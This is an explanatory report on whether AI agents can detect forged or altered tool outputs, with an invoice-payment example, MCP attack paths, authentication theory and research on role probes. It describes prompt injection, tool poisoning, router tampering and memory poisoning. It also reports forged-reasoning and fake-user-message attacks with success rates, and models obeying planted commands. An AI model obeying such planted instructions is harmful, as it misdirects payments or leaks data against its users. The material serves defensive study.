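# Can AI agents tell genuine tool outputs from fabricated ones?

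## What does an agent observe, and who can alter it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to search the web, open files, query databases or run commands. The model produces only text, including requests to use tools. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out each request and returns the result as text, which is called an observation or tool output. The agent's only other sources of information are its training and the user's instructions, and it may spend money or delete files because an observation was wrong.

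Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department has to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800. It doesn't have the supplier's bank account number, so it looks it up. The lookup returns a short piece of text with a number in it, and where the money goes now depends on that text.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's task. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each index an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, which software converts back into text, either a final answer or a tool call. In the invoice example, the model would call a supplier-lookup tool. The scaffold runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt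 now contains the account number, so the model would probably call the payment tool next. The loop ends when the model writes to the user instead of calling another tool.

In Codex, the model carries nothing over from one query to the next. The scaffold resends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier reasoning and tool calls, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A wrong account number therefore stays in the conversation, and the model processes it again at every later step. If the conversation outgrows the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query), Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote this replacement as a summary. Such a summary could keep the account number but omit that it came from a single lookup.

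### One stream of tokens

A model receives everything in its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, with role tags marking the source of each stretch. OpenAI (2025) published the format for its gpt-oss models. Each message starts with a special token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by a header, a token that marks the start of the content, the content itself and an end token. The header gives one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. For a tool message, the header gives the tool's name, so a weather report arrives under the name of the weather function. The model's own words are in the same sequence, under the assistant tag. When instructions conflict, the roles are ranked, with system at the top and tool at the bottom.

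A tag is only a format, though, and models do not reliably follow it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A properly built query stops a database engine from ever running data as a command. A language model has no such barrier, and David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever ‘next token’".

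Even a model that obeyed the tags perfectly would learn only part of a text's origin from them. The tag on the supplier's record names the tool that returned it, but not the person who typed the account number into the database or the machines that handled the text on the way.

### A notation for what the agent sees

Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, have a notation that keeps these things apart. After *i* steps, the history visible to the agent is

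hᵢ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aᵢ, oᵢ)

where each *a* is an action, such as a tool call, and each *o* is the observation that came back. An observation is a pair,

oⱼ = (cⱼ, xⱼ)

in which *c* is the channel that exposed the text to the agent and *x* is the content. Write *q* for the task and π for the agent's way of choosing, which may involve chance. The next action is then a draw from π, given the task and the history:

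aᵢ₊₁ ~ π(q, hᵢ)

For the invoice, *q* is the instruction to pay $4,800, a₁ is the lookup, c₁ is the supplier-lookup tool, x₁ is the text of the record and a₂ is the payment.

The inputs to π do not include the real state of the world, including who owns the bank account. Sheng and colleagues split that state into a workspace (local files, notes and cached data) and an environment (web pages, remote services and everything else outside). The agent observes each only partially, and only through its own actions. An attacker can therefore divert the payment by changing *x*, without altering the model or the agent's record of *c*.

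### The Model Context Protocol

Scaffolds and tools usually exchange these messages through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and the major model providers have adopted, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). A tool server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's machine or someone else's, and a client inside the agent's application connects to it.

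*Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, defines two main requests. The client uses `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and input formats of the server's tools, and this information enters the model's context. It uses `tools/call` to name a tool and supply the arguments. The result is often plain text. In the specification's example, a weather tool returns a few lines giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies for New York, along with an `isError` flag set to false.

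The result format has optional notes on a text's audience, priority and modification time. It has no field for a signature, so nothing in the result lets the client check the notes or the text independently of the server. The specification advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, and a server can publish a schema that describes the form its results must take. Checking results against the schema is worth doing, but it won't catch a thief's account number that has the same number of digits as the real one.

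### Four replies to one lookup

Suppose the lookup returns the supplier's record, which holds the open invoice and the bank account. The reply could take any of these forms:

| Version | What comes back | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The $4,800 invoice and the supplier's own account number | Nothing |
| (b) | The $4,800 invoice and a different account number | A false fact |
| (c) | Everything in (a), plus a line telling the agent to send the company's ledger to an outside address | A planted instruction |
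| (d) | An invoice that breaks off halfway, with a total of $2,400 | A fault |

In version (b), the agent pays the invoice in full and on time, as its user asked, but the money goes to a thief. No step in the run looks out of place, because the agent carries out the attack by doing the task it was given.

In version (c), by contrast, every fact about the supplier is right, and the attack is an extra action that nobody requested. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content that an agent reads through a tool. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

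The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. A scaffold that blocks all of the payment agent's outgoing messages stops it from sending out the ledger, but not from paying the changed account number, because paying the supplier is its job. Comparing that number with last year's paid invoices catches the change but doesn't protect the ledger.

Some cases are hard to classify as either a false fact or a command. Sheng and colleagues describe an agent that must upload a payment report to a given web address. It reads a notice that falsely says the address is out of date and asks it to use a new one. One way to classify such a case is to remove the request and see whether the harm remains. An agent that believes the false claim still has reason to look for the new address, so this case belongs with the false facts. By contrast, removing the command from version (c)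 leaves only the genuine record.

Version (d) has no attacker. Perhaps a size limit cut the invoice after the first of two $2,400 items, and the tool added up what remained. MCP's `isError` flag is for failures that the server detects, such as a rejected date. A server that doesn't detect the cut will return a well-formed but wrong total with the flag set to false. This fault is easier to catch than the theft because the user's task contains the correct sum and a second lookup might return the whole invoice. A thief who controls the tool can return the same false account number every time.

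### From the source to the model

Changing the supplier's record at its source takes the least access of all. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an attacker who "controls content, not code", where the content can be a web page, an email, a support ticket or a product description. One of the goals it lists is to redirect payouts to another account. In the invoice example, the attacker might need only a login to the supplier's profile page, or an email that persuades a clerk to update the bank details. An attacker who uses a web page also needs the agent to find it, which depends on search ranking.

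Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, define a "Man-in-the-Tool" as someone who can change what tools return but can't reach the model's weights, system prompt or internal state. They judge such attacks most feasible against systems that accept content from users or find third-party tools by their descriptions, moderately feasible against agents that search the web, and less feasible against agents confined to a sandbox and a fixed set of interfaces.

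Whoever runs the tool server can return anything. An attacker can either take control of an existing server or get someone to install a malicious one. *MalTool* (2026) describes how attackers do the latter by writing names and descriptions that make a tool look useful, so that users install it and agents call it. The description also enters the model's context, so it can do harm before the agent calls the tool. Hiding instructions in that text is called tool poisoning. The scaffold may offer little protection. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and MCP tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

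Clients and marketplaces find servers by name in a registry, which is a public catalogue. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry requires publishers to prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in the server's name. It holds only metadata and leaves security scanning of the code to others. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server but very little evidence of what the server does.

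A server can also change after installation. Kraishan's August 2026 census of the official registry found 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. Of those, 370 (4.2%) had kept their name but moved their remote endpoint to a different host. Clients that have already installed a server aren't notified when it moves. Many of these moves were presumably ordinary changes of hosting, but Kraishan didn't run the servers, so the census can't confirm this. Such a move is also the closest visible sign of what security people call a rug pull, in which a harmless server turns hostile once it has users. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it has no record of changes in what the tools do.

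Making a switch like this requires access to the publisher's account, either as its owner or by stealing it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identifies leaked GitHub tokens as one way to gain access. With such a token, an attacker can plant malicious descriptions in someone else's server.

Encryption normally keeps outsiders from rewriting a reply as it crosses the network, but some services sit between the agent and the model by design. Many developers send their agents' traffic through a router, a service that gives access to several model providers at one address and helps with keys and costs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the encrypted connection from the agent and opens a new one to the provider, so every prompt, tool output and model response exists in plain text on the router. The router's operator could change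 the account number on its way to the model, or leave the record alone and change the payment call on its way back, which in the notation above alters *a* but not *o*. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in real use that could manipulate tool calls or steal secrets.

Many agents keep a store of notes between sessions, so an old observation can affect a later task. *MemLineage* (2026) describes how the scaffold or the agent writes entries, and a retrieval step later selects some of them and inserts them into a new prompt. To plant an entry, an attacker needs only a document that the agent reads or one click by the user. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional memories.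 Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request that included remembering the company as a trusted source. The success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time. The companies were real businesses seeking publicity, but an attacker could use the same method to store a false bank account for a supplier. Weeks later, the agent would retrieve the account number from its own memory, so there would be no lookup for it to question.

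The scaffold is the last component to handle text before it reaches the model, and its operator can put any text under any tag. Sheng and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the scaffold or the tools and controls only the claims that pass through them.

### Authentic and true

An observation is authentic if it comes from its stated source unaltered and still current. It is true if what it states is correct. The path above shows why an observation can have one property without the other, and version (b) is the clearest case. The agent reads the same false reply, character for character, whether a router swapped the digits or the thief talked a clerk into editing the record. The reply is inauthentic in the first case but authentic in the second, because the database, the server and the network all worked as they should.

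A reply can also be true but inauthentic, as when an impostor server copies the supplier's real account number. An old reply replayed after the supplier has changed banks is neither true nor authentic, even though nobody altered a character. The planted command in version (c) may be authentic, if someone typed it into the notes field of the real record. The short invoice in version (d) is inauthentic if the tool cut it, but authentic if the accounting system had lost the second item. Requiring proof that a record came unaltered from the supplier database would expose the router's swap but not the clerk's edit.

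## Can a forged observation be told from a genuine one in principle?

If a forged reply matches genuine replies in every respect, no model can detect it from its text alone. An agent can still catch the forgery if it has something the forger couldn't copy or control, such as a secret key, a fact it already knew or a separate source. Planted instructions are a different problem, because an agent can ignore a command without knowing who wrote it.

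### Bayes' rule and the perfect forgery

Take the supplier's record from the invoice example. Let F mean that someone forged or altered the record, and G that it is genuine. The agent has a history *h*, and then the text *x* comes back. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(F | x, h) = P(x | F, h) · P(F | h) / P(x | h)

The same formula holds with G in place of F. Dividing one by the other cancels P(x | h) and leaves

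P(F | x, h) / P(G | x, h) = [P(F | h) / P(G | h)] × [P(x | F, h) / P(x | G, h)]

So the odds of forgery after reading the record are the odds beforehand multiplied by the last bracket, the likelihood ratio. It compares how often a forger would produce exactly this text with how often the genuine source would. If forged and genuine records have the same distribution given *h*, the ratio is 1 for every possible text, so reading the record doesn't change the odds.

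When forged and genuine records have identical distributions, no filter can do better than rejecting records at random. Suppose a filter rejects text *x* with probability d(x). It rejects forgeries at a rate equal to the sum of P(x | F, h) · d(x) over all texts, and genuine records at a rate equal to the sum of P(x | G, h) · d(x). Because the distributions are identical, the two sums are equal, so a filter that stops 30% of forgeries also stops 30% of genuine records.

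### The invoice with a 2% risk

Suppose 2% of such records are forgeries. (This rate and the others in the invoice example are invented.) After seeing a perfect forgery, the agent still assigns a 2% probability that the record is forged.

Suppose a careless forger gets the date format wrong in 60% of forgeries, and 5% of genuine records have the same flaw. If 200 out of 10,000 records are forged, then 120 forgeries and 490 genuine records have the flaw. About 20% of the records with the flaw are therefore forged (120 of 610), compared with about 0.9% of those without it (80 of 9,390). The flaw is good evidence of forgery, even though most records that have it are genuine.

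A forger who learns of the check will copy the genuine date formats, mistakes included, and the probability of forgery goes back to 2% whatever the date looks like. An agent that keeps using the old rule is then worse off than one with no rule, because it puts the risk for a clean record at 0.9% when it is actually 2%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an attacker that adapted in much this way. They gave an email assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, user requests that didn't authorize it to send anything. When emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, it replied in 0.67% of cases. A second model then rewrote the emails using feedback on each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts, and got the assistant to reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to put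 the permission in a forged earlier message from the user.

### Deciding whether to pay

The same paper proves that when a genuine record and a forged one can produce the same observation, the agent's two error rates always sum to 1. Suppose the agent pays with probability *p* when it sees that observation. It then wrongly pays the thief with probability *p* if the record is forged, and wrongly withholds payment from the supplier with probability 1 − *p* if the record is genuine. Making the agent more cautious lowers the first error rate only by raising the second.

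That is less serious than it sounds, because the two situations needn't be equally likely. If the risk of forgery is 2%, an agent that always pays has an expected loss of $96 on a $4,800 invoice, so any reliable check that costs less than $96 is worth making.

The theorem also applies only if a deployment contains such a pair of situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every deployment does, and they note that a trusted verifier can separate the two. They expect the problem to persist because attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them, but this argument is informal.

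The Bayesian argument makes three assumptions. The first is that the forger can match the genuine distribution given everything the agent already has, which may be hard for someone who has seen only a few real records. The second is that the agent has a prior. It can't get the 2% by reading indistinguishable records, so that figure has to come from elsewhere, such as an audit of past payments. The third is that the agent has no verification channel, meaning a way outside the forger's control to check an observation. Zhan and colleagues assume in their threat model that agents can't query alternative sources, which is too pessimistic for many real agents.

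### Keys, challenges and prior knowledge

A secret key helps because it lets the receiver reject some messages. Simmons (1986), in *The Practice of Authentication*, shows that authentication is impossible if the receiver has to accept every possible message. In a small example, a sender has two facts to report and four possible messages. The sender and receiver secretly agree on one of four rules, each of which accepts only two of the messages. A forger who doesn't know the rule gets a message accepted half the time.

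The general bound on a forger's chance of success, which Lai, El Gamal and Poor (2008), in *Authentication over Noisy Channels*, set out before extending it, is

P ≥ 2^(−H(K)/2)

where H(K) is the key's entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. The exponent is halved because the key has two jobs. A genuine message has to reflect the key, or the receiver couldn't recognize it, but whatever it reveals about the key helps a forger who intercepts it and substitutes another. Four equally likely rules amount to 2 bits, which gives the one-half in Simmons's example. With a 128-bit key the bound falls to 2⁻⁶⁴, about one in 18 billion billion. With no key it is 1, so some forgery always succeeds. These bounds allow the forger unlimited computing power, whereas practical schemes also rely on forgeries being too expensive to compute.

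The key must not come from the forger, though. *I-HITL* (2026) proves that a service can't detect a forged approval if it can reach the human approver only through an intermediary. The intermediary can run its own copy of the human's side of the protocol, including enrolment, so the service receives exactly what it would if the human had approved. A router could deceive the payment agent in a similar way by substituting its own key for the supplier's.

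To detect an old reply that carries a valid code, the agent can send an unpredictable number with its request and require a reply that depends on both the number and the key. The number alone proves little, since an impostor can copy it back. The agent can also test how a tool behaves. *ProbeID* (2026) shows that telling a genuine tool from an impostor takes on the order of σ²/γ² probes, where σ² measures the noise in the answers and γ measures how far the two tools differ. Halving the difference quadruples the number of probes needed. An impostor could make the difference tiny by forwarding every query to the real tool except the one about this supplier.

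Checking a record against prior knowledge can work better than looking for a telltale flaw, because a forger can't remove some giveaways. A thief who wants to redirect a payment, for example, has to change the account number. Suppose the agent knows last year's number, and 1% of suppliers have changed banks since. A new number appears in every theft but in only 1% of genuine records, so the likelihood ratio is 100 and the probability of forgery rises from 2% to about 67%. If the number hasn't changed, the money goes to the supplier even if someone has forged the rest of the record. This assumes that nobody has tampered with last year's number.

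### When a second source helps

Suppose the agent has no earlier number but can consult two sources. Each has a 2% chance of being forged, independently of the other, and any two forgeries agree. Both sources are genuine with probability 0.98², or 96.04%, and both are forged with probability 0.02², or 0.04%. Otherwise they disagree. If they agree, the probability that both are forged is 0.04/96.08, or about 0.04%.

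If both sources copied the number from the same database, they would agree whether or not it was right, so the risk is still 2%. The risk falls in between if two independent sources reach the agent through one router, and there is a 0.5% chance that its operator is a thief who changes both replies. Agreement then leaves a risk of about 0.56%, roughly 13 times the risk with separate routes.

A similar rule applies to honest mistakes. If *k* reports have normally distributed errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between them, they are worth

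k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). With ρ at 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Verbatim copies add nothing.

The origin of the evidence is therefore what matters. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading rule that traces each cited source back to its "evidence root", such as an interview, a measurement or a dataset. Five news sites that reprint one press release count as one source.

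*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested heavily discounted exact repetitions. But agents that seem to agree independently may be relying on the same source. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drew on one shared feed. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under majority voting and with an added judge that had access to the original material.

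People have the same trouble. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. An accounts clerk looking at the altered record would see the same digits as the agent and could judge them no better from the screen. But the clerk has more ways to verify them, such as phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract. Simmons describes a US military protocol that arranged verification in advance by giving the sender and receiver matching sealed packets of random symbols. The sender opened a packet, added its symbols to the message and encrypted the whole. A forger facing a 20-bit code would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right.

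### The inseparability theorem

An agent could in principle resist planted instructions by refusing to take commands from any tool output. But Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that nothing inside an ordinary language model can guarantee perfect protection against such instructions.

They describe a model that turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and the sequence of vectors into probabilities over actions, Y. The input is trusted instructions *s* followed by untrusted content *u*, and both go through the same embedding function. Their security property, "semantic-faithful control", is

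u ≡ u′ ⇒ Π Y(s‖u) = Π Y(s‖u′)

u ≡ u′ means that u and u′ have the same relevant meaning but different encodings, such as plain English and base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Π keeps only the control decisions: whether to refuse, call a tool, route a request or write to memory. In words, a message's encoding shouldn't affect those decisions, although its meaning may.

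The theorem assumes that trusted and untrusted text share one pipeline, that the architecture doesn't enforce a separation between them, and that the control decisions come out of that pipeline. The proof then has three steps:

1. A vector doesn't fully reveal its origin. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the lowest possible error in guessing which is which is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two distributions differ. A word like "should" starts with the same vector in both kinds of text, so TV is below 1. For the model's later layers, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains.
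2. Untrusted text affects the control decisions, because attention (the mechanism that combines information across tokens) gives it some weight.
3. Training covers finitely many encodings, while a message may have infinitely many. Good behaviour on the tested ones doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

They conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee the property for every input.

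This is reasonable as a statement about guarantees. But the last lines of the proof conclude that the equation fails for some untested encoding, when the steps show only that training does not guarantee that it holds. For example, a model that refused every tool call would make the same tool decision for every encoding despite its shared embeddings.

The property also differs from resistance to planted instructions. A model that obeyed "send the ledger" in every possible encoding would satisfy it perfectly, and a model that never obeyed planted commands would still violate it if it refused to process some harmless text in base64.

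The first step also applies to vectors one at a time, whereas a model has the whole sequence, including the role tags. Pant and colleagues reply that an attacker can forge the tags. A scaffold can prevent this by never converting outside text into the special tokens that mark roles. Even a simple program could then recover every label. Whether the model reliably acts on those labels is an empirical question.

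The evidence supports the practical worry. Pant and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which adding meaningless strings to harmful requests turned refusals into compliance. But in their own experiment, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, refused the harmful request in all five types of attack, and only the length and wording of their answers changed. There seems to be no published rebuttal of the theorem. A month before the theorem appeared, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) listed the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

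### Does the theorem bind a deployed agent?

The theorem applies only to the model itself. Pant and colleagues exclude systems with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, systems with hard limits on attention, and systems in which external software makes the control decisions. A scaffold that enforces permissions belongs to the last group, but only for the decisions it makes itself. If it runs whatever call the model requests, the model is still making those decisions.

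Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a positive result for whole systems in which a trusted planner fixes an agent's tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. At the first untrusted read, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. A computer-checked proof shows that such an agent leaks only what it would leak if its model never obeyed planted instructions. The proof allows almost any misbehaviour by the model, provided that each planted instruction triggers a single call and the timing of the model's obedience is fixed in advance.

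In version (c) of the invoice example, the monitor would withdraw the email tool before the lookup, but the agent then couldn't email the supplier. Dongol's proof also doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, such as an unauthorized payment, or agents whose model chooses every call, as in Codex's loop.

None of this helps with the false account number in version (b). Permission checks don't establish whether returned facts are true (*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, 2026). Telephone networks had a similar limit. In the 1980s, phone companies moved control signals to a separate channel so that whistling into a phone no longer affected the switches (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*), but callers could still lie to each other.

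### Limits on filters

Other proofs concern software that inspects text. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, when a model can produce any string, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For policies that depend on what a program will do when run, no such algorithm exists in general, so every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes may be rare, because the result puts no lower limit on the average error rate. The payment agent faces a different obstacle, since it could easily compare two account numbers but doesn't have the correct one to compare against.

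*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of step-by-step computation. If such puzzles are secure, someone can construct a model and a set of harmful prompts that the model can decode but no sufficiently fast filter can tell from ordinary ones. Because the model is built for the proof, the result shows that a fast filter can't protect every possible model, but not that fast filters fail on the models people use.

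## How does a model judge where a piece of text came from?

Even when a scaffold keeps outsiders from forging role tags, models often mistake one source for another. Experiments from 2026 show that models judge a text's source by its wording, position and plain-text labels as well as by its role tags. Attackers can exploit this to pass off planted instructions as the user's own. False facts can mislead a model even when it identifies their source correctly.

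### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to give different authority to text from different sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed this by analogy with operating systems, which let only trusted code run in "kernel mode", with full access to the machine. Language models were in effect running every instruction in kernel mode, including instructions from strangers. Under the proposal, when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one with more privilege. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current work assigns privilege by role label, with tool output at the bottom.

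In the invoice example, the system prompt might forbid payments above $10,000, and the user asks the agent to pay $4,800. The supplier's record should only provide information, so if it contains a request for the company's ledger, as in version (c), the agent should not act on that request.

According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data teaches a similar lesson even without special examples, because the replies in it mostly follow system and user text. But in that data, user text also sounds like a request, and tool output looks like a web page or a table, so a model can learn to recognize sources by either their tags or their wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods work almost perfectly until an attacker supplies text whose wording doesn't match its tags.

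### Role probes

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which cue prevails. They examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from these numbers, in this case the token's role.

Training such a probe on real conversations would give misleading results. Text in user tags usually sounds like a user, and text in reasoning tags usually sounds like reasoning, so the probe could score well by learning style alone.

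Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text for each model and making five copies of each passage, each in a different kind of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant (the model's visible answer) and tool. The copies had the same words, so the probe could only learn how the tags changed the hidden states. They also added random filler text so that the probe couldn't infer a passage's role from its position.

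For a token with hidden state *h*, the probe gives each role *r* a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The weights *w* and the constants *b* come from training, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probe is linear because each role's score, wᵣ · h + bᵣ, is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, and define "Userness", "Toolness" and "Systemness" in the same way. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate both on new web text and on real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data.

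### Wording against tags

The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the visible answers. When Ye and colleagues removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness. Although the probe had learned only the effect of tags, it responded to the style of the text even when the tags conflicted with that style.

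They then ran a similar test on four models, using 200 conversations with everything in tool tags. This imitates a planted instruction, which sounds like a user but arrives in a tool output. If the models judged the source of text only by its tags, the users' text would have close to 0% Userness and 100% Toolness.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
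| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags did have some effect, since the switch lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the wording mattered far more.

Position also mattered, at least in gpt-oss-20b. When Ye and colleagues inserted the model's standard system prompt, with its correct tags, 100 tokens into a conversation, the prompt averaged only 5% Systemness. Untagged text at the very start came close to 100%.

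### Forged reasoning

Attackers have reason to imitate a model's own reasoning, because the model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without rechecking them. Ye and colleagues wrote text that imitated a model's private reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They added it to 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and sent these to six OpenAI models. The requests succeeded about 60% of the time on average, compared with at most 4% when they were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. Success rates were above 80% on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models.

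Forged arguments worked about as well when they were absurd (60%) as when they were plausible (63%). One absurd argument was that the request was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt.

In the agent version, the agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts for most models and 26% for gpt-oss-20b. When the page also contained forged reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70% across all the models.

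Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase the forgeries sent with the harmful requests, keeping the argument but removing the reasoning style. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rephrased forgeries. Across 626 attempts using original and rephrased forgeries, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

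Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary planted commands, without forged reasoning. They put one fixed command to upload the secrets file into 212 different frames, which attributed the text to the user, to a tool, or to no source. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% where the command's Userness was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Frames that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the claimed role, with each increase of ten percentage points multiplying the odds of success by about 1.8.

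A model can also confuse sources without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite cases where Anthropic's Claude wrote text that sounded like a user's command, then treated it as a real command in later turns. An agent could give itself permission to make a payment this way.

### Do the probes reveal the mechanism?

Ye and colleagues conclude that models encode style and tags as the same signal, and that the resulting confusion makes these attacks work. Their experiments are good evidence that wording changes both the probe readings and the success of attacks, but weaker evidence for this explanation of why.

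A probe finds a pattern that separates its training examples, but that pattern may represent something other than the text's source. For example, both a reasoning tag and text that sounds like reasoning lead the model to predict more reasoning-like text. A probe that detected this prediction would give high CoTness in all three versions of the tomato conversation, even if the model represented the tags accurately elsewhere in its hidden states.

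The experiments also changed the text rather than the hidden states, so rephrasing might have weakened the forgeries for some other reason. A more direct test would shift the hidden states toward "user" and check whether the agent then obeys. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while an average of four other probes' directions raised it to 53%. An accurate probe therefore may not have found what drives the behaviour.

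The evidence is also limited by the range of models. The forged-reasoning attack also worked on three models from other developers, GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2 (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%), but the rise from 2% to 70% comes only from gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues say that this model's roles are unusually easy to separate with a linear probe, and that the reasoning role is not easy to separate in many models. They also reported in June 2026 that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. These models seem to have learned to reject reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, so they would still be judging by style, but more strictly.

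In the one partial replication so far, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and measured the Systemness of planted instructions. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. For successful attacks it was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. This fits the theory, although the gap on Gemma is small and the successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in length or wording.

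### Imitation tags and plain-text labels

Edelman and colleagues found that wording only partly explains how models judge where text came from. A model could identify every source correctly by finding the last genuine special token and reading the role after it, and they proved that a transformer with just two layers can do this. To test real models, they asked each one whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. Some conversations had misleading wording, and others consisted of random web text with imitation role markers spelled out in ordinary characters.

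Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading wording but failed on the imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the wording. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong every time in both tests. Extra training on misleading wording raised its accuracy to 100% on new examples of such wording but left it at 0% on imitations of its own role markers. Extra training on imitation markers did the reverse. These results are evidence against the claim that models judge by style alone, but they support the broader claim that models rely on cues an attacker can forge.

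Edelman and colleagues tested an attack that combined both cues. They placed a fake user message in a tool output, asking the agent to carry out a task such as wiring an invoice total to an outside account. Five of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, carried out the planted task at least 98.5% of the time. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 72.5% of the time.

This setup favoured the attacker because its tools didn't escape any characters in the planted text, whereas many real tools do. In AgentDojo, a common test environment for attacks on agents, the attack failed against Opus 5 under the default formatting. But it worked when the tools returned JSON, another common format, even with quotation marks and line breaks escaped.

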